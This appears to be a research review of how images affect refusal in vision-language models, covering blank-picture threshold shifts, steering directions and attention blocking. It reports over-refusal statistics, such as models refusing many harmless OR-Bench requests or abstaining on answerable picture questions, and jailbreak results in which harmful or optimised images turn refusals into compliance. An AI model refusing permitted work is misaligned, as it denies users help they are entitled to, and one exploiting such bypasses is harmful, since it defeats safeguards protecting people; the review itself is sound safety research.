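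The main models also date from 2023 and 2024. JRS-Rem lowered attack success on HADES from 11.1% to 2.0% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 2.4% to 0.9% in Qwen3-VL-8B. The low starting rate in Qwen3-VL-8B leaves few harmful answers with which to test either explanation.

### Detecting harm without acting on it

A probe can detect that a request is harmful even in a model that has never learnt to refuse. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests were already distinguishable in base language models, before instruction training. The instruction-trained versions differed in how strongly their feed-forward networks turned this information into refusal. If recognising harm means only that a probe can detect it, models probably recognise harm very often, but this does little to explain why they answer harmful requests.

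*SafeDepth* (2026) studies language models that skip some layers to save computation. For 62 of 200 requests, a probe at layer 20 classified the request as harmful, but the model still gave a harmful answer. Skipping a single later layer sometimes turned a refusal into a harmful answer.

*Compositional Unalignment* tests whether vision-language models use the information that probes detect. Lee and colleagues studied requests whose image and text are each harmless alone but dangerous together, in models they had trained to refuse such requests. They computed directions in nine standard ways and removed each from the hidden states. In one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, four of the directions distinguished harmful combinations from harmless ones perfectly (AUROC 1.00). Removing them lowered the share of safe answers by only 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points, whereas removing random directions lowered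 it by 10.5 points. The directions that lowered safety much more also made many answers incoherent.

This shows that near-perfect detection is weak evidence of a role in refusal. The model may still use what it detects, because the same information may exist elsewhere in the hidden state and survive the removal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a similar result in a text model asked about invented places and other fictitious names. One direction identified the fictitious names perfectly, but removing it barely changed the model's predictions.

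The evidence that models recognise harm but fail to refuse has the same gap. Wei and colleagues controlled refusal by changing the direction that separates refused from answered requests, but their claim about recognition depends on the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, which they did not change.

### When a model withholds what it can see

A model can also have visual information and still abstain from answering. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Phi-3-Vision harmless questions about pictures. They repeated each question with an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. On VQA-v2, a set of everyday picture questions, Qwen3-VL-8B abstained 32% of the time with the instruction and never without it.

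To test whether the picture still mattered, they corrupted it and measured the change in the score $z$ of the first word of the original answer at each layer:

$$V_\ell = z_\ell^{\text{clean}} - z_\ell^{\text{corrupted}}$$

The picture still affected this score when the models abstained. Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the models kept the visual evidence and withheld the answer. But when a model abstains, its first word is part of the abstention, so this result shows that the picture influenced the abstention, not that the model had the right answer available.

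Their interventions address this better. They computed a refusal direction as the average state for abstentions minus the average for answers, then subtracted or added that direction. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B with the cautious instruction. GQA tests reasoning about objects and their relations, and POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture.

| Test | Abstained, before → after subtraction | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
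|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | 32% → 9% | 63% → 81% | 5% → 10% |
| GQA | 28% → 5% | 53% → 63% | 19% → 32% |
| POPE | 56% → 1% | 41% → 68% | 3% → 33% |

Adding the direction instead raised abstention on VQA-v2 to 45%. In all three models, changes in the late layers had the largest effect.

On VQA-v2, most of the extra answers were correct, so the model had often abstained on questions it could answer. On POPE, the share of correct answers rose by 27 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 30. Guessing "yes" or "no" would give a similar split, so many of the abstentions on POPE may have reflected real uncertainty.

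The study supports the general idea that late layers can determine whether the model answers, separately from what it perceives. It is only indirect evidence about harmful requests, because the instruction was about uncertainty and every question was harmless. The direction for saying that a picture doesn't show the answer may differ from the direction for refusing to help.

### Why both sides may be right about different requests

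To refuse an implicitly harmful request, a model must first work out what the picture shows and judge that helping would be harmful. If the request is explicitly harmful, the model can judge the harm from the text alone. Zou and colleagues studied implicit requests and Wei and colleagues studied mainly explicit ones, so images could keep the model from recognising harm in implicit requests and weaken its refusal of explicit ones.

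For explicit requests, the blank-picture experiments by Zhang, Feng and colleagues favour the account of Wei and colleagues. Placing a picture after the request changed refusal but not the model's states at the request's words. The information about harm in those states must therefore have been intact, although less of it may have reached the last input token. A harmful picture can also give the model a reason to comply. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* reports that in about half of the cases where such a picture turned a refusal by Qwen2.5-VL-7B into compliance, the answer began by referring to the picture.

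Zou and colleagues also asked the models directly whether implicit requests were harmful. The models were less accurate with images than with text until ShiftDC corrected their hidden states. This supports the view that images impair recognition of harm. But the question referred to "the Request", which was neutrally worded, so a model that interpreted this as only the text could reasonably have answered no.

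Failing to recognise harm doesn't seem to explain every implicit case either. In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested six models that accept video, using harmful videos with neutral questions on the same topic. They first asked each model to label four attributes of the video. They also measured a refusal score, which is the component of the hidden state along the difference between the mean hidden states for refused and other inputs. The score's scale differs between models, so scores are comparable only within a row.

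| Model | Correct video labels | Attack success, harmful video and neutral text | Refusal score, neutral text only | Refusal score, harmful video and neutral text | Refusal score, harmful text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94.8% | 59.1% | −0.06 | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.3% | 42.7% | −0.11 | −0.13 | 0.01 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 95.0% | 36.1% | 18.17 | 20.70 | 30.88 |
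| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.5% | 49.1% | −19.29 | −0.16 | 3.69 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 88.5% | 47.8% | −8.13 | 10.79 | 41.97 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 81.1% | 55.2% | 4.16 | 9.72 | 23.94 |

All six models described the videos fairly well, but the refusal score was lower for harmful videos than for harmful text. The harmful videos raised the score above its level for the neutral text in four models and lowered it below that level in the two Qwen models. No harmless video was tested for comparison, so the change could come from the harm in the video or from the presence of any video.

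Describing a video correctly is also easier than judging that a request about it is harmful. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found cases where a model could identify a hazard in a picture when asked but still judged the input safe. So although the label test rules out poor perception as the main cause, it doesn't show that the models recognised the request as harmful.

When Zhang, Fu and colleagues told the models to summarise the visual evidence and base their safety decision on it, the average attack success rate fell from 48.3% to 0.8%. The models must therefore have been able to extract the relevant information from the videos, but they may not have recognised the harm until the instruction made them look for it. All the videos in this test were harmful, so the result doesn't show how often the instruction would cause over-refusal.

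JRS-Rem also worked on implicit requests, lowering attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 67.0% to 35.3% on HADES and from 67.2% to 19.1% on MM-SafetyBench. This result is hard to interpret because the correction moves the model's state towards that of the text alone, and neutral text contains no harm to refuse. The model may have declined because the text referred to an image whose influence the correction had reduced, rather than because it recognised harm.

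### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive test would measure harmfulness and refusal separately in the same vision-language model. Researchers could compute a direction for each from text requests, as Zhao and colleagues did for text models, and check that each direction has its expected effect. They could then apply both directions to harmful requests that the model refuses as text but answers when an image is included.

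Researchers would need to compare the harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, with similar wording and the same type of picture. For example, a request to open a stolen bicycle's lock could be paired with one from an owner who has lost the key. The researchers would then restore one signal at a time to the level it has when the request is text only, while holding the other fixed at the point of intervention. They would have to leave later layers free to change, so that a restored harmfulness signal could still lead to refusal.

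| Test on harmful requests answered with an image | If the image hides the harm | If the model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the harmfulness signal | Well below its level for text | Close to its level for text |
| Restore only the harmfulness signal | Refusal returns | Little changes |
| Restore only the refusal signal | Refusal returns | Refusal returns |

Existing corrections mostly resemble the last row, where both explanations predict the same result. The second row would distinguish between the two explanations, provided that random directions and other meaningful directions of the same size did not have the same effect.

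The researchers should run the test separately on explicitly and implicitly harmful requests. For the implicit ones, the text-only version would need an accurate description of the image, since the neutral text alone doesn't contain the harm. They could also ask the model whether helping with the whole input would cause harm, and have it answer with one of two neutral labels so that a tendency to say "no" isn't mistaken for a judgement about harm.

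## Whether the content of the image matters, or only its presence

Wei and colleagues found that harmful detail in a picture can make LLaVA-1.5 more likely to comply. But even a blank picture changes refusal. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested 17 open models from nine families to measure how much of an image's effect comes from its presence alone. Five of the models have a reasoning mode that can be switched off, and the researchers tested these with it on and off, for a total of 22 settings.

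Each setting used 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests from OR-Bench, a collection made to study over-refusal. The harmless requests sound risky; one, for example, asks about creating a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. No request mentions a picture. Another open model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether each answer was a refusal, counting both direct and indirect refusals.

### Separating the threshold from the ability to detect harm

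A model that starts refusing more harmful requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, distinguishes these two cases. It treats the model as if it gave each request a suspicion score and refused whenever the score passed a threshold. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap.

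Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Two quantities follow:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The separation $d'$ measures how well refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal threshold $c$ measures how suspicious a request must look before the model refuses, so a lower $c$ means more refusals. Here is the calculation for Qwen3-VL-2B:

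| | Text only | With a blank picture |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, $H$ | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Harmless requests refused, $F$ | 40.0% | 74.1% |
| $z(H)$ | 1.287 | 1.852 |
| $z(F)$ | −0.253 | 0.646 |
| Threshold, $c$ | −0.517 | −1.249 |
| Separation, $d'$ | 1.540 | 1.206 |

The threshold fell by 0.73. Zhang, Feng and colleagues report this as +0.73 because they reverse the sign, so that positive means stricter. They also correct slightly for rates near 0% or 100%, which makes almost no difference here. The separation between harmful and harmless requests fell too, so the model did not get better at recognising harm. It refused more of both, but the increase was mostly in refusals of harmless requests.

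System prompts, the developer's standing instructions to a model, have a similar effect on text requests. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with eight types of system prompt. Every model had a lower threshold with prompts that stressed refusing than with prompts that stressed answering, while the separation changed by less and not as consistently. A lower threshold is unsurprising when the prompt tells the model to refuse, but a blank picture contains no instruction.

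### Ten stricter settings and seven looser ones

The blank picture shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, judged by whether the 95% interval excluded zero. The threshold became stricter in ten of them and looser in seven. The last column of the table shows the effect, measured in 17 settings, of neutral filler text with as many tokens as the picture.

| Setting | Shift, blank picture | Harmful refused, text → blank | Harmless refused, text → blank | Shift, one photograph | Shift, filler text |
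|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | +0.76 | 71.0% → 89.2% | 5.8% → 23.0% | +0.84 | +0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.73 | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | +0.86 | −0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.69 | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% | +0.63 | +0.85 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | +0.64 | 72.5% → 86.1% | 8.6% → 28.6% | +0.52 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.52 | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% | +0.53 | −0.06 |
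| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mixed version | +0.48 | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% | +0.69 | +0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +0.38 | 94.0% → 97.6% | 46.9% → 61.3% | +0.37 | +0.06 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning | +0.15 | 76.8% → 77.4% | 3.5% → 6.2% | +0.23 | +0.36 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | +0.13 | 90.1% → 92.5% | 63.5% → 67.0% | +0.18 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +0.09 | 97.1% → 97.9% | 40.6% → 42.5% | +0.16 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | +0.03 (unclear) | 92.7% → 91.6% | 40.9% → 45.3% | +0.08 | – |
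| GLM-4.6V-Flash | −0.05 (unclear) | 79.8% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 19.5% | −0.38 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | −0.08 (unclear) | 95.8% → 95.3% | 57.6% → 52.2% | −0.13 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.11 (unclear) | 99.2% → 99.1% | 87.4% → 83.9% | −0.14 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.12 (unclear) | 98.6% → 98.9% | 81.4% → 71.1% | +0.10 | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −0.26 | 95.4% → 89.6% | 31.5% → 27.8% | −0.32 | −0.29 |
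| Pixtral-12B | −0.29 | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | −0.22 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −0.54 | 97.5% → 93.4% | 50.8% → 27.8% | −0.49 | −0.05 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning | −0.64 | 77.1% → 60.7% | 12.9% → 2.4% | −0.54 | +0.41 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | −0.85 | 93.9% → 69.6% | 43.6% → 20.2% | −0.50 | −0.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Clean version | −0.85 | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning | −0.95 | 90.7% → 71.0% | 22.9% → 3.0% | −0.92 | −0.19 |

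The result held under a second judge, Llama-3-70B, which agreed with the first on 95.3% of about 86,000 answers. Every setting that was clear under both judges shifted the same way. A stricter correction for the 22 comparisons removed only Qwen3-VL-32B from the 17.

Nor does it depend on the bell-curve model. The researchers also counted, within each set of requests, how many the model refused only with the picture ($a$) and how many only without it ($b$), and computed

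$$\log\frac{a + 0.5}{b + 0.5}$$

For harmless requests in Qwen3-VL-2B, this measure was +2.47, or about 12 new refusals for every new answer. In all 14 settings where the measure changed clearly for both sets of requests, it changed in the same direction for both.

A shift in the refusal threshold does not explain the results for every model. With the picture, Pixtral-12B refused half as many harmful requests but still refused about 4% of harmless ones. A threshold shift large enough to halve refusals of harmful requests would have cut refusals of harmless requests to under 1%, so the picture mainly made Pixtral worse at distinguishing the two. Across the 22 settings, models' ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests clearly fell in eight, rose in three and did not clearly change in 11.

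The picture can also have an effect when the threshold shift is unclear. With the blank picture, Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning refused harmless requests 10 points less often and harmful ones about as often, which is an improvement.

Here a larger Gemma 3 model became stricter, while Pixtral and one version of LLaVA-1.5 became looser. This difference between models may explain why images pushed Gemma3-4B towards refusal in tests by D'Incà and colleagues but seemed to push LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral towards compliance in tests by Yin and colleagues.

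These figures count refusals, not harmful answers, so the fall in refusals probably overstates the gain to an attacker.

### Photographs, more pictures and filler text

In most settings, an ordinary photograph had much the same effect as the blank picture, which suggests that the effect did not depend on how the blank picture looks. The shifts from one fixed photograph correlated at 0.97 with those from the blank picture, and the shifts from a rotating set of 20 photographs correlated at 0.93. The average shift was 0.42 for the blank picture and 0.43 for each photograph condition.

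Some models differ greatly from the average. MiMo-VL without reasoning refused 93.9% of the harmful requests as text, 87.5% with the fixed photograph and 69.6% with the blank picture. Compared with text alone, Kimi-VL-Instruct refused more harmful requests with the blank picture but slightly fewer with the 20 photographs. A picture's content can therefore affect refusal even when it is unrelated to the request.

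The size of the picture mattered little. Of the settings with a clear shift, 12 could take a picture smaller than the standard one, and in 11 of those the smallest picture produced at least 77% of the standard shift. Changing the size or number of blank pictures never reversed the direction of the shift. But in Kimi-VL-Instruct, four small pictures shifted the threshold by +1.24 and one standard picture by +0.63, although both inputs used a similar number of tokens.

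A picture also makes the input longer, and the added length alone could affect refusal. Fifteen settings had both a clear shift and a matching filler text. The filler had far less effect than the picture in nine of them and the opposite effect in two. In the other four, from Gemma-3-12B, InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL, the filler had at least as much effect as the picture, so length could explain the shift there.

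The filler text came before the request, but the picture usually came after it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the filler after the request, in 12 settings with a clear shift. The picture still had the larger effect in ten of them. This counts against the simple idea that extra tokens weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the request, because words should do that just as well as pictures do.

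### What happens inside the models

Zhang, Feng and colleagues then looked for the point where the picture affects refusal. Their results are relevant to Jiang and colleagues' delay account, in which the refusal signal comes too late because the model uses layers to combine the picture with the text.

In 19 settings the picture came after the request, so it didn't change the hidden states at the request's words. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of them, so the picture can't have delayed the processing of those words. Any delay must arise at later positions, such as the template markers before the answer.

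To test whether those later positions use information from the picture, the researchers blocked them from attending to it at every layer. The picture stayed in the input, so its length and position did not change.

| Model and requests | Text only | Blank picture | Blank picture, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL, harmless | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
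| LLaVA-1.5 Clean, harmless | 20.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed, harmful | 87.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Kimi-VL-Instruct, harmless | 10% | 26% | 17% |

Blocking every route from the picture removed all of the effect in MiMo-VL and part of it in Qwen3-VL-8B and both versions of LLaVA. In Kimi-VL the change was too small to be certain with only 100 requests. MiMo-VL refused more with the block than it did with text alone. This excess must come from the block itself or from the later tokens' shifted positions, but the experiment had no control to separate the two. In LLaVA the picture comes before the request, so blocking also changed how the model processed the request's words.

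In Qwen3-VL-8B, they also blocked nine layers at a time. Refusals fell by 10 points when they blocked layers 0 to 8 or layers 9 to 17, and by 15 points when they blocked layers 18 to 26. Blocking the last nine layers made no clear difference. The picture therefore starts to influence refusal early and stops well before the final layer, so its information does not seem to arrive too late to be used.

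In the next test, the researchers measured the refusal signal at the last input token, as Zhao and colleagues had done in text models. They used text-only requests to work out how the refusal rate depends on the signal. They then used this relationship, and the signal measured with the picture included, to predict how refusals of harmless requests would change.

| Model | Observed change in refusals | Change predicted from the signal |
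|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +27.6 points | +15.4 points |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| MiMo-VL | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL-Instruct | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed | +15.2 | −0.2 |

In three models, the signal had moved in the expected direction before the answer began. In Kimi-VL and the Mixed version of LLaVA, it hardly moved, although the refusal rate changed. Either the image affects refusals in these two models through something that a direction derived from text does not capture, or it does so while the model writes the answer. The test shows that the signal's strength changes, but not whether its peak comes later, as it would under the delay account.

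The last test changed the hidden state directly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers measured the average shift that the blank picture caused at the last input token, at layer 18 of 36. Adding this shift to 100 harmless text requests raised refusals from 44 to 65, compared with 81 when the picture itself was added. Subtracting it from the same requests with the picture lowered refusals from 81 to 64. The shift therefore accounts for about half of the picture's effect, while random vectors of the same size changed the count by at most five. In this model, the picture acts at least partly by pushing the hidden state in a particular direction, which can be explained without a delay. The test covers only one model, which became stricter, so it provides little evidence about why others become looser.

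None of these tests tracks when the refusal signal peaks, so they do not rule out a delay in the seven looser settings. A delay is unlikely, though, because a model has more to work out in a photograph than in a blank picture, so a delay should make the photograph weaken refusal more. In six of the seven settings, the fixed photograph weakened refusal less than the blank picture did. Jiang and colleagues' account could still apply to pictures that carry part of the request, which this study did not test.

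### How far the two data sets conflict

Zhang, Feng and colleagues say their results disprove the conclusion of *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusal depends primarily on the text, but the two studies disagree less than that suggests. Both tested the effect of a blank picture on five of the same models, one using VISAFE-EVAL and the other OR-Bench. The table gives refusal rates without and with the picture.

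| Model | Harmful, VISAFE-EVAL | Harmful, OR-Bench | Harmless, VISAFE-EVAL | Harmless, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% → 95.6% | 90.1% → 96.8% | 6.1% → 15.3% | 40.0% → 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% → 98.5% | 96.9% → 98.5% | 2.0% → 5.3% | 50.3% → 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% → 97.0% | 97.1% → 97.9% | 1.1% → 0.9% | 40.6% → 42.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% → 91.2% | 95.4% → 89.6% | 3.0% → 3.3% | 31.5% → 27.8% |
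| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% → 98.3% | 99.2% → 99.1% | 2.4% → 3.1% | 87.4% → 83.9% |

The two studies nearly agree on harmful requests. The main difference is in the harmless ones. VISAFE-EVAL uses ordinary questions, chosen because models answer more than 95% of them, and harmful requests that nearly all the models refuse. With so few borderline cases, even a large threshold shift changes few answers. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the signal detection formulas give a shift of about +0.58 on VISAFE-EVAL, not far from the +0.73 on OR-Bench.

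"Primarily" is also a claim about relative size, and the text still has the larger effect. Without a picture, the ten models in VISAFE-EVAL refused on average 92.6% of the harmful requests and 2.6% of the harmless questions, a gap of 90 points. Adding the blank picture never changed a model's refusal rate by more than about 10 points. Even on OR-Bench, the text makes a difference of 50 points in Qwen3-VL-2B, and the picture makes a difference of at most 34. But the blank-picture study shows that the image matters a great deal for requests near the threshold, where a model's decision is least certain.

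### When the content matters

VISAFE-EVAL also provides evidence that an image's content matters. On average, models refused 2.6% of the harmless questions with no picture, 4.6% with a blank one, 13.9% with an ordinary photograph, 18.0% with a harmful picture and 29.2% with a picture of a harmful request in typed words. In OR-Bench, by contrast, photographs and blank pictures had similar effects. One possible reason is that a model given an everyday question and an unrelated photograph may say that the photograph doesn't contain the answer, which a judge could count as a refusal.

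Relevance can also reduce refusals. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, tested two models that they had trained on VLGuard's safety data. They gave each model safe instructions in three forms:

| Refused | Text only | With a white picture | With a related picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.6% | 42.2% | 32.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 38.0% | 48.7% | 42.5% |

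Both models refused most often with the white picture. Adding an image raised refusals, but by less when the image fitted the instruction. Ding and colleagues suspect that the safety data taught the models to answer pictures with stock apologies.

For harmful requests, the HADES results of Li and colleagues can be used to roughly separate the effect of an image's presence from the effect of its content. A blank image accounted for about two thirds of the rise in attack success on LLaVA-1.5, and the content of a related photograph added the rest. Wei and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often as a harmful image becomes clearer, which is consistent with content having an effect.

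In the audit by Yin and colleagues, harmless and jailbreak images shifted the hidden states in nearly the same direction, which suggests a similar division.

The division between the effects of an image's presence and its content in LLaVA-1.5 may not hold for other models. If any picture makes a model refuse more often, harmful content could make it refuse less often, and the two effects could cancel out. A study that compares only text-only prompts with prompts containing harmful pictures would then find no effect, so it also needs a blank or unrelated picture as a control.

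### Calling an image tool before the request

Some newer systems let a model work with images while it reasons, for example by calling a tool that crops or marks up a picture and returns the result. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a step changes how a model responds to a later harmful request. The model first solved a harmless visual puzzle with an image tool, then received one of 202 MM-SafetyBench questions with the picture the benchmark supplies for it. As a control, some runs began instead with a completed text-only exchange.

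| Attack success rate | Direct question | After using an image tool | After a harmless text exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6% | 28.2% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.1% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.0% | 21.8% | 44.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.1% | 23.3% | 43.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 41.6% | 34.7% | 44.1% |
| Pixtral-Large | 54.0% | 39.1% | 51.0% |

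The attack success rate fell in all seven models after they had used the tool. To test whether the returned image was responsible, Tian and colleagues replaced it in Qwen3-VL-235B. The replacement's content made almost no difference to the rate, which was 24.8% with a harmless image, 26.2% with an unsafe-looking one and 25.7% with a plain white or noise image.

They conclude that the process of calling the tool makes the model safer. The returned image may also be necessary, since the text exchange without one had little effect. An extra image alone was not enough. When a generated image was placed before the question, the rate was still 38.1% if the image was neutral and 35.6% if it was harmful. The safety gain seems to require both a tool call and a returned image, whatever that image shows.

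Tian and colleagues computed a direction inside Qwen3-VL-8B from unsafe answers to safe ones. On direct questions, adding it lowered the attack success rate from 36.6% to 23.8%, about as much as using the tool did. Subtracting it after tool use raised the rate from 24.8% to 31.7%. They don't report a control using a random direction. Five identical runs of the tool condition gave rates from 17.3% to 24.8%, so changes of a few points are weak evidence of an effect. Tool use lowered the rate by more than that in most of the models.

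All 202 questions came from a benchmark of unsafe requests, so the study can't show whether tool use made the models better at recognising harm or only more likely to refuse. If tool use lowered their refusal threshold, as a blank picture does in some models, they would also refuse more harmless requests. Running the same comparison on OR-Bench's harmless requests would show which happened.

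## Whether the design of fusion or the training makes the difference

A blank picture makes some vision-language models refuse more and others refuse less, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues do not explain why. Possible causes include training and the design of fusion, meaning how and where a model combines image and text. If design is the cause, models with the same design should respond to images alike, and models with different designs should respond differently. Existing models allow a rough check of both predictions.

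### Changing refusal before fusion

The image encoder never receives the text, so any change inside it comes before fusion. Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, changed the encoder's hidden states in Qwen3-VL-4B. At each layer they took the average state for unsafe pictures minus the average for safe ones and scaled this direction to length one, written $\hat e$. They then stretched or reversed the component of every image token along it:

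$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat e)\,\hat e$$

The new component is $1 + \alpha$ times the old one. With $\alpha = 4$, the component becomes five times as long, and with $\alpha = -4$, it reverses direction and becomes three times as long. The table gives the share of pictures the model refused. The safe pictures were hard cases.

| $\alpha$ | Layers 7–10, unsafe | Layers 7–10, safe | Layers 18–20, unsafe | Layers 18–20, safe |
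|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 96% | 88% | 84% | 20% |
| −2 | 82% | 30% | 82% | 26% |
| 0 (no change) | 84% | 32% | 84% | 32% |
| 1 | 94% | 60% | 82% | 32% |
| 2 | 70% | 44% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 6% | 8% | 80% | 66% |

Karamat and colleagues conclude that the early layers allow strong control of refusal in both directions. But refusal of safe pictures changed almost as much as refusal of unsafe ones. At $\alpha = 4$ the model no longer distinguished the two groups, perhaps because it could no longer recognize what the pictures showed.

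The researchers did not test a random direction as a control, and these layers seem sensitive to disturbance in general. When they shrank all the image states in these layers by 15%, the model refused every unsafe picture, 99% of the safe ones and all of a separate set of ordinary photographs.

In layers 18 to 20, the direction clearly separated safe from unsafe pictures, but changing it hardly affected refusals of unsafe ones. The researchers take this as evidence that a layer can distinguish harmful pictures from safe ones without controlling refusal. However, refusals of safe pictures rose from 20% to 66%. The design of Qwen3-VL may also have weakened the effect of late changes, because the decoder receives features from several depths of the encoder, and a change at layer 18 can't alter features taken from earlier layers.

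So changes before fusion can alter refusal, at least in this model. Karamat and colleagues found a similar pattern of separation in InternVL2.5-4B but did not test an intervention on that model. They also did not show that an ordinary picture produces shifts like the ones they imposed.

### Similar fusion layers, different refusal

The layer-masking study by Song and colleagues lets us compare where fusion happens in different models. The early layers at which accuracy collapsed without the image tokens were in similar places in all seven models. The models differ mainly in whether they have a late layer where the image matters again, which the paper calls a "review" layer. LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InstructBLIP and VIP-LLaVA have one, while Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL do not.

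A second measure supports this. Song and colleagues compared how each layer spreads its attention over the image tokens, $p$, with how the final layer does, $q$:

$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_j \left(\sqrt{p_j} - \sqrt{q_j}\right)^2}$$

This distance is 0 when the two patterns are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It generally fell with depth, but in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT it rose again at layer 29. In the two Qwen models it stayed small after layer 24.

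These results come from question answering, but if the location of fusion also determined safety, models with the same fusion pattern should be about equally safe. InstructBLIP-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B both have a review layer and use Vicuna-7B as their language model, yet attacks succeeded about twice as often on LLaVA in the JailBreakV tests by Luo and colleagues. The comparison is imperfect because the two models also prepare their image tokens differently.

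A cleaner test is to swap the order of the picture and the request within one model. Fusion can begin at many more positions if the picture comes first. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tried both orders in Qwen3-VL-8B. A blank picture raised refusals of harmless requests by 27.6 percentage points when it came after the request and by 29.6 points when it came before. The refusal signal at the last input token accounted for 56% of the rise when the picture came after the request and 83% when it came before. The order therefore made almost no difference to how much refusal rose, though it may have changed how the picture affected refusal.

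### Comparing four designs

Adapted and natively multimodal models usually share the same basic architecture, so comparing them tests the order of training more than the design of fusion. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* found the same gap between text and images in both groups. When given harmful pictures with a neutral question, the six adapted models refused 68% of the time on average and the four natively multimodal ones 61%. Rates varied much more within the natively multimodal group, which had both the lowest and the highest of all ten models. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 93.4% to 50.8%, so how a model reasons can matter far more than whether its developer calls it natively multimodal.

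The blank-picture results for Qwen3.5-9B look more promising for native training, since the picture caused no clear shift with reasoning on or off. But one model can't establish the cause, and with reasoning off, Qwen3.5-9B already refused most of the harmless requests as text, so its refusal rate had little room to rise.

Cross-attention is a different design because the image tokens never join the text sequence, but the image still seems to matter most in the middle of the network. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) tested this in Llama-3.2-Vision-90B by switching off some of its cross-attention layers. The model kept all of its overall score on picture questions when only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 were active, but only 39.5% of it when just the others were.

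There is little evidence on refusal in cross-attention models, and most of it comes from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the smaller of the Llama 3.2 vision models. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* found that this model's refusal of harmful text did not carry over to images. Language models adapted to take image tokens in the text sequence fail in the same way.

Shared-token models turn both images and words into discrete tokens and are trained on both from the start. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) found that optimised images could also jailbreak the Chameleon models, which have this design.

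None of these comparisons isolates the effect of fusion design, because the models also differ in their language models, data and safety training. They do show that harmful image requests can succeed under every design tested.

### One architecture, opposite effects

Two pairs of models test the second prediction, that models with the same design should respond alike. As before, a lower threshold means more refusals, and a positive shift means a stricter model.

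| Model | Threshold, text only | Threshold, blank picture | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Clean | +0.25 | +1.10 | −0.85 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mixed | −0.65 | −1.13 | +0.48 |
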